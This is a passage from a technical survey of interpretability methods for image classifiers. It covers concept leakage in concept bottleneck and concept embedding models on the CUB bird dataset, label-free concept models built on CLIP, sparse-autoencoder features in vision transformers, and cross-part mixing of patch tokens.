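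Training can even favour inferring wing colour from the species over reading it from the photograph. Suppose six of ten photographs of Q show black-winged males and four show brown-winged females. The majority vote labels all ten as black-winged. A network that went by the visible wing colour would match the label in six photographs, while one that looked up the species would match all ten.

In their audit of CBMs, Saralajew and colleagues found that the species lists and the workers' answers agree on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers with the highest certainty rating raises agreement to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreements. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present and the species list marks it as absent. Hidden parts can explain only about a third of the cases, because they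 lead workers to mark an attribute as absent when the species list marks it as present.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% against the lists only by predicting traits from the species. Koh and colleagues' models scored about 97%. The conclusion is a little too strong, because some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes, and a model that identified traits in photographs more accurately than the workers would agree with the lists more often. But even a model that identified every trait correctly would disagree with the lists on some photographs, such as one of a brown-winged female whose species is listed as black-winged.

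The audit also includes a comparison that doesn't depend on this ceiling. A CBM trained on the species lists matched the workers' answers 81.1% of the time, while one trained on the workers' answers matched them 80.0%. Training on what is typical of a species therefore predicts workers' answers about individual photographs at least as well as training on those answers does. High attribute accuracy against either set of labels is poor evidence that a model predicts wing attributes from the wing in the photograph.

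### Information that no attribute names

Attribute scores can also carry species information because they are numbers, not yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model tends to give "red breast" a score of 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for another. Both scores mean yes, but the linear layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is an example of *concept leakage*, in which class information reaches the prediction through concept scores or hidden features without being evidence for the named concepts.

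Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C_i is the true value of attribute i, Ĉ_i is the model's representation of it and Y is the species, class information leaks when

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

The predicted score Ĉ_i leaks information about another attribute j when it shares more information with C_j than the true attribute C_i does, or I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j). A yes-or-no attribute carries at most one bit, but a score with many possible values can carry more. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits.

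In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on knee X-rays by training CBMs to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using only one concept at a time. The joint models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while predictors given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models' scores evidently contained information about the grade that the concepts themselves did not. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those of the predictors given the true value.

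A concept embedding model (CEM) makes room for extra information on purpose. For each attribute, it computes two vectors from the photograph, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a score p between 0 and 1. The species layer receives the mixture

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻.

In the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues audited, each vector contains 16 numbers, so the species layer receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers instead of 112. When a person corrects an attribute, p becomes 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors come from the photograph, so either can contain details that are not among the 112 attributes. During training, a program corrects a random quarter of the attributes so that the species layer learns to respond to corrections.

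The user of a concept embedding model (CEM) sees only p, the predicted probability that a concept is present. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) found that CEMs leak information between concepts, in addition to the class information they carry by design.

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of each model's accuracy its visible scores can explain. They froze the model and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from those scores. They repeated this with the scores rounded to yes or no and, for the CEM, with the full vectors.

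| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species lists | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, species lists | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, workers' answers | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM, workers' answers | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

A probe on the CEM's visible scores is less accurate than the CEM itself, by 7 percentage points with species lists and by 15 with workers' answers. A probe on the vectors closes most or all of this gap, so the probes are strong enough to find the information. A CBM predicts species only from its scores, so its smaller gap probably reflects differences in how the probe and the model's own species layer were trained.

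With species lists, rounding the scores barely lowers accuracy, because the pattern of yeses and noes is enough to identify the species. The CEM's rounded scores differed from the nearest species list in only about 4 of 112 places, and choosing that species was right 70.5% of the time. With workers' answers, rounding lowers the CEM's accuracy by 13 points, so much of the species information was in the exact values. Rounding therefore remedies leakage through exact values, but it does not stop a model from looking up the species in the list.

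### Evidence from the wrong part

Researchers suspected well before the audit that attribute scores came from the wrong parts of the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affected a score. On CUB, the maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour missed the leg. Both problems occurred with joint and independent training. But they showed maps for only a few photographs, and warned that existing saliency methods might be unsuitable for CBMs.

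*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports more examples. In a photograph of a Le Conte's Sparrow, a model correctly predicted a bill shorter than the head without needing to see the bill. Attributes with similar scores often had similar maps, even when they described different parts, as one would expect if the scores came from a shared judgement about the species.

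*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* turned such examples into a benchmark, which most concepts in standard models failed. The benchmark crops each photograph to the bird's bounding box and compares each attribute's map with the position of the matching body part, using regions of 90 by 90 pixels.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed the photographs instead of relying on maps. They blacked out the area around one part, leaving any pixels that were closer to another part, and measured the average change in the attribute scores on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, covering the part an attribute describes, such as the tail for "tail colour", changed its score hardly more than covering an unrelated part. The changes were 0.113 and 0.107 for a CBM, 0.035 and 0.034 for a CEM, and 0.053 and 0.052 for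 a variant with concepts written by a language model.

Correlations between traits in real birds are probably a large part of the reason. Raman and colleagues also made artificial pictures in which the shape in one position doesn't predict the shape in another. On these, the CBM's scores changed by 0.500 when they covered the relevant shape and by only 0.052 when they covered an irrelevant one. The CEM did poorly even here, with changes of 0.380 and 0.355, so correlated traits can't be the whole explanation.

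They also derived a formula for how well a model can predict an attribute that it never looks at. Suppose that s other attributes are informative about it, that each takes its informative value with probability at least β, and that the prediction is then wrong with probability at most α. The error can be as low as

α + (1 − β)^s.

With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10, this is about 8%. The second term is the chance that none of the ten attributes takes its informative value, assuming they vary independently. Bird traits don't, so the formula is only a rough guide for CUB, but it shows how a few head traits could be enough to predict the tail.

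### Restricting what each score can use

Saralajew and colleagues went further by rebuilding the model so that they could control what each attribute score depended on. Their network computes a vector z_i for attribute i at every location in the photograph and compares it with a learned vector p_i. The attribute's score is the highest cosine similarity:

s_i = max over locations of cos(z_i, p_i).

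The network was trained on attributes only and then frozen, and a probe was used to measure how much species information its attribute scores contained. The probe received only these scores, so it couldn't use any other information from the image.

They then varied how much of the photograph each feature could depend on. A feature in an ordinary ResNet-50 can depend on most or all of it. A BagNet is a similar network in which each feature depends only on a small square of fixed size. The results below are for models trained on species lists.

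| Backbone | Area behind each feature | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the features to 33-pixel squares removed about two fifths of the recoverable species accuracy but only 5 points of attribute accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores came from outside a local patch. Some of that information was surely legitimate, since a wing pattern or body shape doesn't fit in a small square. They acknowledge that changing the backbone may change more than the area each feature can use.

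They point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' answers support. The comparison makes the restricted model look better than it should, because the model learned from species lists, and the true lists identify every species. When they trained the same design on workers' answers, the probe reached only 25.2%.

The effect of joint training is easier to interpret because the backbone stays the same. With the species penalty added to the BagNet-33 model, species could be predicted from the model's scores with 55% accuracy, up from 43%, but attribute accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

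Another experiment tested the effect of vector length. A standard CBM scores an attribute with a dot product, w_i · g = ‖w_i‖ ‖g‖ cos θ_i, so a score can rise because the feature vector g gets longer, even if g points no closer to the attribute's direction. In one such model, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 reduced attribute accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

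### Where the scores peak and what blurring does

Saralajew and colleagues compared the BagNet-33 model's score peaks with CUB's keypoints, using a measure called the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK). They describe its radius as 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but their formula uses 15% of 224 pixels, the side of the cropped picture. A peak therefore counts as a hit if it is within about 34 pixels of the keypoint. A circle of that radius covers about 7% of the picture, half as much as it would if the formula used the diagonal.

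With species lists, only 18% of the peaks for body attributes were hits, compared with 21% for wings, 3% for legs and 1% for tails. A random point would hit the tail more than 1% of the time unless the tail was right at the edge of the picture, so the tail peaks were consistently elsewhere. Training on workers' answers raised the figure for wings to 39%.

A stricter test used pairs of attributes with the same description but different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. It measured how often the peak for each attribute was closer to its own part than to the other one. This happened 51.9% of the time with species lists and 56.9% with workers' answers, where guessing would give 50%, so even the better model could barely distinguish between similar traits.

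The position of a peak means little for an ordinary CBM or CEM, because the model's features can depend on the whole image. The blurring test works on any model, so Saralajew and colleagues also applied it to a CEM, and blurred other areas for comparison. They used models trained on species lists.

| Average drop in attribute score | BagNet-33 model (scores from −1 to 1) | CEM (scores from 0 to 1) |
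|---|---|---|
| Attribute's own part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated part blurred | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Random area blurred | 0.082 | 0.017 |

Blurring clearly changes the BagNet-33 model's scores. The CEM's scores barely move, and blurring an unrelated part has almost the same effect as blurring the relevant one. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user looking for the reason would see almost the same list of traits as before.

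The small drops don't prove that the CEM ignored the part. Its scores are probabilities, and a probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes even when the raw score behind it changes a lot. If the raw score fell by half, from 6 to 3, the probability would fall only from 0.998 to 0.953. Raw scores are therefore worth measuring too, but a user who sees only the probabilities could still miss such a change.

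### When leakage helps

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also worked on CEMs, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. A list of concepts rarely includes everything needed to identify a class, so a model confined to the list can't be accurate. He tested this on CUB with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independent CBM reached 47.6% species accuracy, while a hybrid model, which passes 500 unlabelled numbers to the species layer alongside the 22 attribute scores, reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well.

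The danger is that the hybrid learns to rely on the 500 numbers and ignore the attributes, in which case correcting an attribute does nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is an extra training penalty,

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with every attribute set to its true value), y).

The penalty is large when the model still gets the species wrong after someone corrects all the attributes, so it pushes f to use the attribute values and to take from the other numbers only what the attributes leave out. He calls leakage benign when the extra information is complete in this sense and separate from whatever a correction changes.

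With the penalty, correcting attributes did improve the hybrid's accuracy. Its species layer also relied on much the same attributes as the independent CBM's. The two models shared, on average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM. Marcou and colleagues got a similar result with a related design. With 500 extra variables and no such penalty, corrections had almost no effect on accuracy, but with the penalty they worked well.

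This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that the attribute list was the problem. Marcou and colleagues found that a linear classifier given the true values of the 22 attributes identified species with 84.9% accuracy, while a CBM using its own yes-or-no predictions of them reached 47.9%. Most of the CBM's errors therefore came from mispredicting the 22 attributes, not from lacking the other 90. The leaked information in a hybrid may partly compensate for poor attribute predictions.

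None of Espinosa Zarlenga's measures tests where an attribute score comes from. A hybrid model that inferred wing colour from the head could still predict the labels accurately, give wing colour a sensible weight and respond properly to corrections taken from a species list. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be benign, but argue that researchers need to know where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

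The two groups disagree about whether CUB's 112 attributes are complete, but each is right about the labels it uses. Marcou and colleagues call the attributes complete because the species lists identify every species, while Saralajew and colleagues call them incomplete because the workers' answers don't. The lists are so informative because the majority vote gives every photograph the typical traits of its species, whether or not they are visible.

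The audit covers only one dataset and doesn't include a vision transformer. Its 37.5% reference figure depends on a single worker's answers for each photograph. The CBM and CEM used a ResNet-18 on uncropped pictures, while the restricted models used crops around the bird, so the blurring results are safest to compare within each model. The peak test includes only attributes that the model correctly predicted as present, so it can't show what causes false alarms.

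Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the scores depended on the evidence that a person would check, but they didn't test corrections. A direct test would measure how often the model predicts the right species after people correct only the traits they can see in a photograph.

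## Concepts found without attribute labels

Few datasets have attribute labels like CUB's, so researchers have looked for ways to build concept models without them. One method uses a language model to write descriptions of each species and a second model to compare them with the photograph. Another uses a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in a trained network's features that people might recognise. Neither method needs attribute labels for training, so researchers can use CUB's to check the results.

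### Descriptions scored by CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together. The image network is usually a ViT, though convolutional versions exist. If v(x) is the vector of photograph x and t_j is the vector of description j, the concept score is their cosine similarity:

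s_j(x) = v(x) · t_j / (‖v(x)‖ ‖t_j‖).

A linear layer then turns the concept scores into species scores, as in an ordinary CBM. The score of species c is Σ_j W_cj s_j(x) + b_c, with the weights W and offsets b learned from the species labels.

*Language in a Bottle* (2022) introduced a model of this kind called LaBo. GPT-3 writes many descriptions, and an algorithm selects a varied subset that helps to separate the classes. For the Eared Grebe, a water bird, the descriptions with the largest weights include "black body with a long, slender neck" and "black and white plumage that is striking in the sunlight". A person could check the first against a photograph, but it is unclear how to score the second when the bird is not in sunlight. The paper also found that CLIP is worse at matching specific descriptions to pictures, which is a problem for CUB because similar species differ only in specific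 details.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) extends the idea to backbones other than CLIP by training a layer on top of the backbone to imitate CLIP's concept scores. The paper warns that GPT-3 may leave out important concepts and that the method works best where CLIP performs well. It recommends using concept labels for small, specialised datasets that have them.

*V2C-CBM* (2025) compares several methods on CUB, all using CLIP with a ViT-L/14. A linear classifier trained directly on the image vectors reached 84.5% and LaBo 81.9%, so using descriptions lowered accuracy only slightly. DCLIP, which averages CLIP's similarity to each species' GPT-3 descriptions without training, reached only 63.5%. Most of LaBo's advantage over DCLIP probably comes from learning W on labelled birds.

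### Random words and random concepts

High accuracy is weak evidence for the descriptions, because meaningless ones often do nearly as well. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced DCLIP's descriptions with random words and characters and matched its performance, with both a ViT-L/14 and a convolutional ResNet-50. The prompts still contained the class names, so CLIP could recognise a Blue Jay from the words "Blue Jay" whatever followed them. Combining random and GPT-written descriptions improved the results, so the GPT-written ones may still help.

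Concept bottlenecks have a different problem, because their linear layer doesn't receive the species name. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) cites an earlier finding that randomly selected concepts approach the accuracy of carefully selected ones as the number of concepts grows, and explains why.

Suppose a backbone describes each photograph with just two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and an ordinary classifier scores some species as 3z₁ − z₂. Now replace the two numbers with two arbitrary concepts, "loud music" = z₁ + z₂ and "teacup" = z₁ − z₂. The linear layer can give "loud music" a weight of 1 and "teacup" a weight of 2, and the total is

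(z₁ + z₂) + 2(z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ − z₂.

The new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, but it now explains them in terms of music and teacups. ("Loud music" is a real example of a concept that Srivastava and colleagues found in a label-free CBM.)

The same thing happens with longer vectors. Let the backbone produce d numbers, let the species score be w · z, and let k concepts be random weighted sums of those numbers. Srivastava and colleagues proved that the best linear layer on the concepts reproduces the species score with an expected squared error of at most

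λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as features.

This applies to CLIP's scores too, since the cosine similarity with a fixed description is a weighted sum of the numbers in the normalised image vector. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, that vector has 768 numbers. An unrestricted linear layer could therefore use the scores for 768 descriptions, fewer than four per species, to recover everything a linear classifier can use in the image vector. The descriptions could be about anything, as long as no text vector is a weighted sum of the others, so concept leakage can occur even without attribute labels.

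Giving the linear layer the true concept values tests whether it uses the scores as concepts. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier study that did this. A classifier trained on the true yes-or-no values was almost perfectly accurate, but one trained on CLIP's scores had very low accuracy when given the true values, in some cases close to 0%. Scale may explain part of this failure, because CLIP's similarities usually fall in a narrow range and the true values are all 0 or 1. Still, a user who corrected a concept to its true value could easily make such a model's predictions worse.

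### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts each species can use. If W has one row for each of C species, the number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per row:

NEC(W) = (1/C) Σ_c Σ_j 1[W_cj ≠ 0].

They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to read. To reach this number, they train the linear layer with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, then remove the smallest remaining weights.

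Their own model, VLG-CBM, also labels the concepts differently. A language model lists visible features of each species, and an object detector called Grounding DINO looks for them in each training photograph. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence. The table shows accuracy on CUB with two convolutional backbones. The "average" columns average over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

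| Concepts | CLIP ResNet-50, NEC 5 | CLIP ResNet-50, average | ResNet-18, NEC 5 | ResNet-18, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 random concepts | 25.4% | 40.1% | 68.9% | 73.4% |
| LM4CV | 3.6% | 15.3% | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4% | 52.7% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | 59.3% | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 66.0% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

LM4CV connects every species to every concept, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five concepts for all 200 species. This explains why it does worse than random concepts.

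Srivastava and colleagues conclude that an NEC of 5 controls leakage because random concepts are then much less accurate. This holds for the CLIP backbone, where VLG-CBM is 35 percentage points more accurate than random concepts. With the ResNet-18, the difference is only 7 points, and random concepts are 15 points more accurate than the label-free CBM. The ResNet-18 had probably already learned to separate the bird species. It also produces 512 numbers, so the 512 random concepts lose no information, and the classifier can use the five that best suit each species. A limit of five therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean anything, and a model's accuracy is hard to interpret without the random baseline for the same backbone.

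The limit has a clearer benefit for explanations. Many concept models show the user only the few concepts with the largest contributions. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species and counted how many predictions on CUB changed. For models without an NEC limit, 49% of predictions changed for the label-free CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, compared with only 0.12% for VLG-CBM trained with an NEC of 5. A five-concept explanation of a LaBo prediction therefore leaves out much of what determined it.

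Later papers have adopted the measure with different limits. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models at an NEC of about 30, which lets arbitrary scores contribute more to predictions. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead arranges the decisions in a tree, where each decision can use only its own concepts. With random concepts, this model reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes, which was less than an ordinary bottleneck reached with random concepts.

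*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that VLG-CBM still leaks because its concept labels depend on the class. The detector checks each photograph only for features listed for its true species. Suppose the language model lists a yellow throat for one warbler but omits it for another that also has one. The training labels will then mark yellow throats only on the first species, and a model must tell the two species apart to reproduce those labels. CUB's shared attribute lists cause the same problem, and limiting the number of concepts doesn't address it.

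### Breaking a patch token into sparse features

Language models can only suggest concepts that the image network might use, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from what the network has computed. A single number in a patch token may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. The SAE rewrites the token as a combination of features from a large set, ideally with only a few active at once, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

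In the version used by Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, an encoder turns a patch token x into feature activations f(x), and a decoder tries to rebuild the token from them:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i(x)|.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed token. The second penalises each active feature in proportion to its activation, so training favours using features on the tokens where they most improve the reconstruction. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Each feature's column in W_dec is a direction that the decoder scales by the feature's activation and adds to the reconstruction. Stevens and colleagues keep every column at length 1, because otherwise training could lower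 the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

They trained the SAE on 100 million patch tokens from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/16, computed from ImageNet photographs. Each token has 768 numbers, and the SAE has 24,576 features, 32 times as many. They chose λ by looking at the features each setting produced and judging which were best.

The features come without names, so people usually name them by looking at the pictures that activate them most. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives some reason for confidence in this method. Raters, including 16 people from outside the field, found SAE features easier to interpret than the network's original neurons at every layer, without knowing which they were looking at. But the pictures were of general objects, and an easy interpretation can still be wrong. In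 *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the CUB photographs that most activate one feature share a white throat and black eyes. These photographs alone can't show whether the feature responds to the throat, the eyes or something else the birds have in common.

### Removing the blue from a Blue Jay

Stevens and colleagues test whether a feature's name fits by changing the feature and seeing how the prediction changes. They trained a linear classifier on the class token of the same CLIP model, and it correctly identified 79.9% of CUB's test birds. In their main example, it correctly identifies a Blue Jay.

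The user selects the patches on the bird's wing. The software adds up the feature activations over those patches, picks the strongest features and shows other pictures that activate them. The pictures for one feature show blue feathers, which suggests that the model recognises the jay partly by its colour.

To test this, the software lowers the feature's activation, decodes the result and adds back the part of the token that the SAE had failed to rebuild. If f′ is the edited list of activations, the new token is

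x′ = (x − x̂) + W_dec f′ + b_dec = x + W_dec (f′ − f).

Everything cancels except the change in the chosen feature, so errors in the SAE's reconstruction don't affect the comparison. Suppressing the feature changes the prediction from "Blue Jay" to "Clark Nutcracker", a similar bird without blue plumage.

Stevens and colleagues give three more examples. Suppressing a yellow-feather feature changes the predicted species from Tropical Kingbird to Gray Kingbird. Suppressing a black-necklace feature changes it from Canada Warbler to Wilson Warbler, which has no necklace. Suppressing a red-feather feature changes it from Purple Finch to Field Sparrow.

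Like Prompt-CAM's test of its heads, these experiments change the model's computation, so they provide better evidence than a heat map. The Blue Jay example shows that this direction in the patch tokens affected this prediction. It is much weaker evidence that the direction represents "blue feathers". Nutcrackers and jays belong to the same family, so suppressing a feature that represents "looks like a Blue Jay" might also have changed the prediction to a nutcracker.

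Stevens and colleagues also chose the four examples by hand and don't report how often suppression has the expected effect. They don't compare it with suppressing an unrelated feature by the same amount, which might also change some predictions to a similar species. A researcher could use CUB for a fuller test by suppressing the feature in every photograph of a bird whose wings are annotated as blue, doing the same for birds without blue, and counting how often the prediction changes to a species that differs mainly in colour.

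### Where a feature is active and what activates it

The blue-feather feature got its name partly from the patches where it was active. This can be misleading in a ViT, because the token at one patch also contains information from other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) therefore looked for the parts of the image that cause a feature to activate, in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*.

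One study trained sparse autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14, using ImageNet photographs. It traced a feature's activation at one patch back through the network to the input. The tracing method resembles Chefer and colleagues', but starts from a feature's activation instead of a class score. One feature, which the study calls "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but the trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

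Han and colleagues checked the traces with an insertion test that measured the feature's activation instead of a species' probability. In every layer they tested, the activation recovered faster when they inserted patches in the order ranked by the trace than in the order ranked by activation. This supports the causal maps, though results from incomplete images should be read with caution.

They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose active patches didn't match the trace. They found few before layer 9, all active only at the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22 of 24. By this subjective count, most features were active roughly where their causes were, but the exceptions were concentrated in the late layers. Stevens and colleagues' SAE also used a late layer, so it is worth checking whether the wing really activated the blue-feather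 feature. None of Han and colleagues' tests used bird photographs specifically.

### Turning an edited feature back into a picture

Even a correct causal map can't separate two properties of the same patch, such as the colour and the pattern of a wing. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) try to separate them by strengthening or weakening one feature in the patches where it is most active, then turning the edited tokens back into a picture with a decoder trained for this purpose. In one example, the photographs that most activated the feature showed birds with pale tails, but the feature might also have represented the tail's pose or flight. Strengthening it turned the tail feathers white.

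To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on two large ViTs, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. For each dataset they sampled 1,000 features and found five pairs of test photographs per feature. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. A multimodal model, GPT-5.6-Terra, saw some evidence about the feature and had to say which photograph activated it more. Guessing would give 50%. The results for CUB were:

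| Evidence about the feature | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| Most active photographs | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Most active photographs and edited pictures | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Most and least active photographs | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Most and least active photographs and edited pictures | 71.4% | 71.1% |

The edited pictures raise accuracy by 1.1 to 1.7 points, while showing the least active photographs, which takes no new technique, raises it by 6 or more. The gain from edited pictures is fairly consistent. When Gu and colleagues added them to the most and least active photographs, accuracy rose in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network.

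The most worrying result for naming bird features is that GPT-5.6-Terra scored only 9 points above guessing with written descriptions, even though it wrote them itself after seeing the photographs that most activated each feature. On ImageNet, scores with descriptions were 74.1% and 71.1%. Features learned from bird photographs seem harder to put into words, so a short label like "blue feathers" may leave out much of what the feature responds to.

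Gu and colleagues also fed the edited pictures back into the network to see whether the feature had changed as intended. For patch features, it moved in the right direction 64.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, a picture edited to show more of a feature didn't activate it more strongly, and the SAE, the decoder or both could be at fault.

Features of the class token did better, at 87.0%. The decoder can't turn the class token into an image, so Gu and colleagues use gradients to find the patch features that most influence it and change those together. On NABirds, combining at least 32 patch features changed the target with less effect on other features than following the gradient directly did. One such edit gradually turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

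### Scoring sparse features against people's concepts

A low reconstruction error doesn't make an SAE's features understandable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of SAE on the patch tokens of three vision transformers. On CUB, all nine combinations explained more than 92% of the variation in the tokens.

In the interpretability test, one model captioned each cell of a 4 by 4 grid over each photograph. A language model read the captions and a feature's activations for five photographs, then described what the feature seemed to mean. It used that description to predict the feature's activations in ten other photographs from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. On CUB, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.35, compared with −0.01 in a control with shuffled captions.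 The simplest sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were hardly sparse, with about half of their features active at a time.

The scores may be low partly because the captions omit details that separate species. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model's scores with those of 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62 over 14 pictures, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. But the study covered only two features, "branches" and "water", so it provides little evidence of how well the method scores wing patterns.

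In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features directly with CUB's 312 attributes. They trained SAEs on the class tokens of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and a small DINOv2 transformer. For each attribute, they looked for up to three features that together are active on the photographs with that attribute and inactive on the rest.

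Suppose five photographs show a striped belly. Feature A is active on three of them and on no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.75. Feature B is active on the remaining two and on one bird without stripes. If a photograph counts as striped when either feature is active, the pair finds all five striped bellies with one false positive, and F1 rises to 0.91. The search picks the best single feature, sets aside the photographs that feature explains, looks for the feature that best matches the rest, and stops when F1 no longer improves.

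Small groups of features matched the attributes better than single features did, so one trait often seems to be split among several features. All the SAEs matched the attributes much worse than classifiers trained on the attribute labels did, which shows that the class token contains attribute information that the SAEs don't isolate. Mistakes in the workers' answers also lower the scores.

A feature could still match an attribute only because it responds to another trait that often occurs with it. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird at a time, then checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. With one common kind of SAE on CLIP, larger dictionaries matched the attributes better, up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.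 This advice may not apply to Stevens and colleagues' 24,576 features, because CUB's training set provides only 5,994 class tokens, which a large SAE can easily overfit.

The edits also switched on or off an average of 21% of the feature groups matched to unedited attributes. Klotz and colleagues call this low, but repainting a bird's breast could still change what the features indicate about its bill or tail. Some of these changes may come from generator errors, since the researchers estimate that up to about a tenth of the edits they didn't check by hand are faulty.

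Of the four photographs that most strongly activated the features matched to "orange upperparts", three showed birds with orange underparts. The features responded to the colour but not to which part of the bird it was on.

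## Whether the features at a part describe that part

An explanation that attributes a transformer's answer to a bird's beak assumes that the patch tokens there mainly describe the beak. That assumption is undermined by *cross-part mixing*, in which the features at one part's location hold information from the rest of the image. Two groups measured cross-part mixing on CUB in 2026, one by testing what the features at each part can predict and the other by isolating the parts from one another.

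### How the wing gets into the beak

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the ViT, reports that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers.

Small amounts of mixing accumulate across layers. Suppose the beak's tokens put 20% of their attention outside the beak in every layer. If each layer's output is half old token and half new mixture, as attention rollout assumes, each layer replaces 10% of the beak's content with content from elsewhere. After 12 layers, only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the content would have stayed in the beak throughout.

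A trained network could still learn to keep its tokens local. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels mostly did so until its last layer. They applied the final classifier to the last layer's patch tokens, one at a time, instead of to the class token. Classification from a single patch token was correct 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 84.2% for the class token. Many of those patches must have covered background or an uninformative part of the object, so their tokens had taken in information from elsewhere. This matters because part-based explanations usually use features from the last layer.

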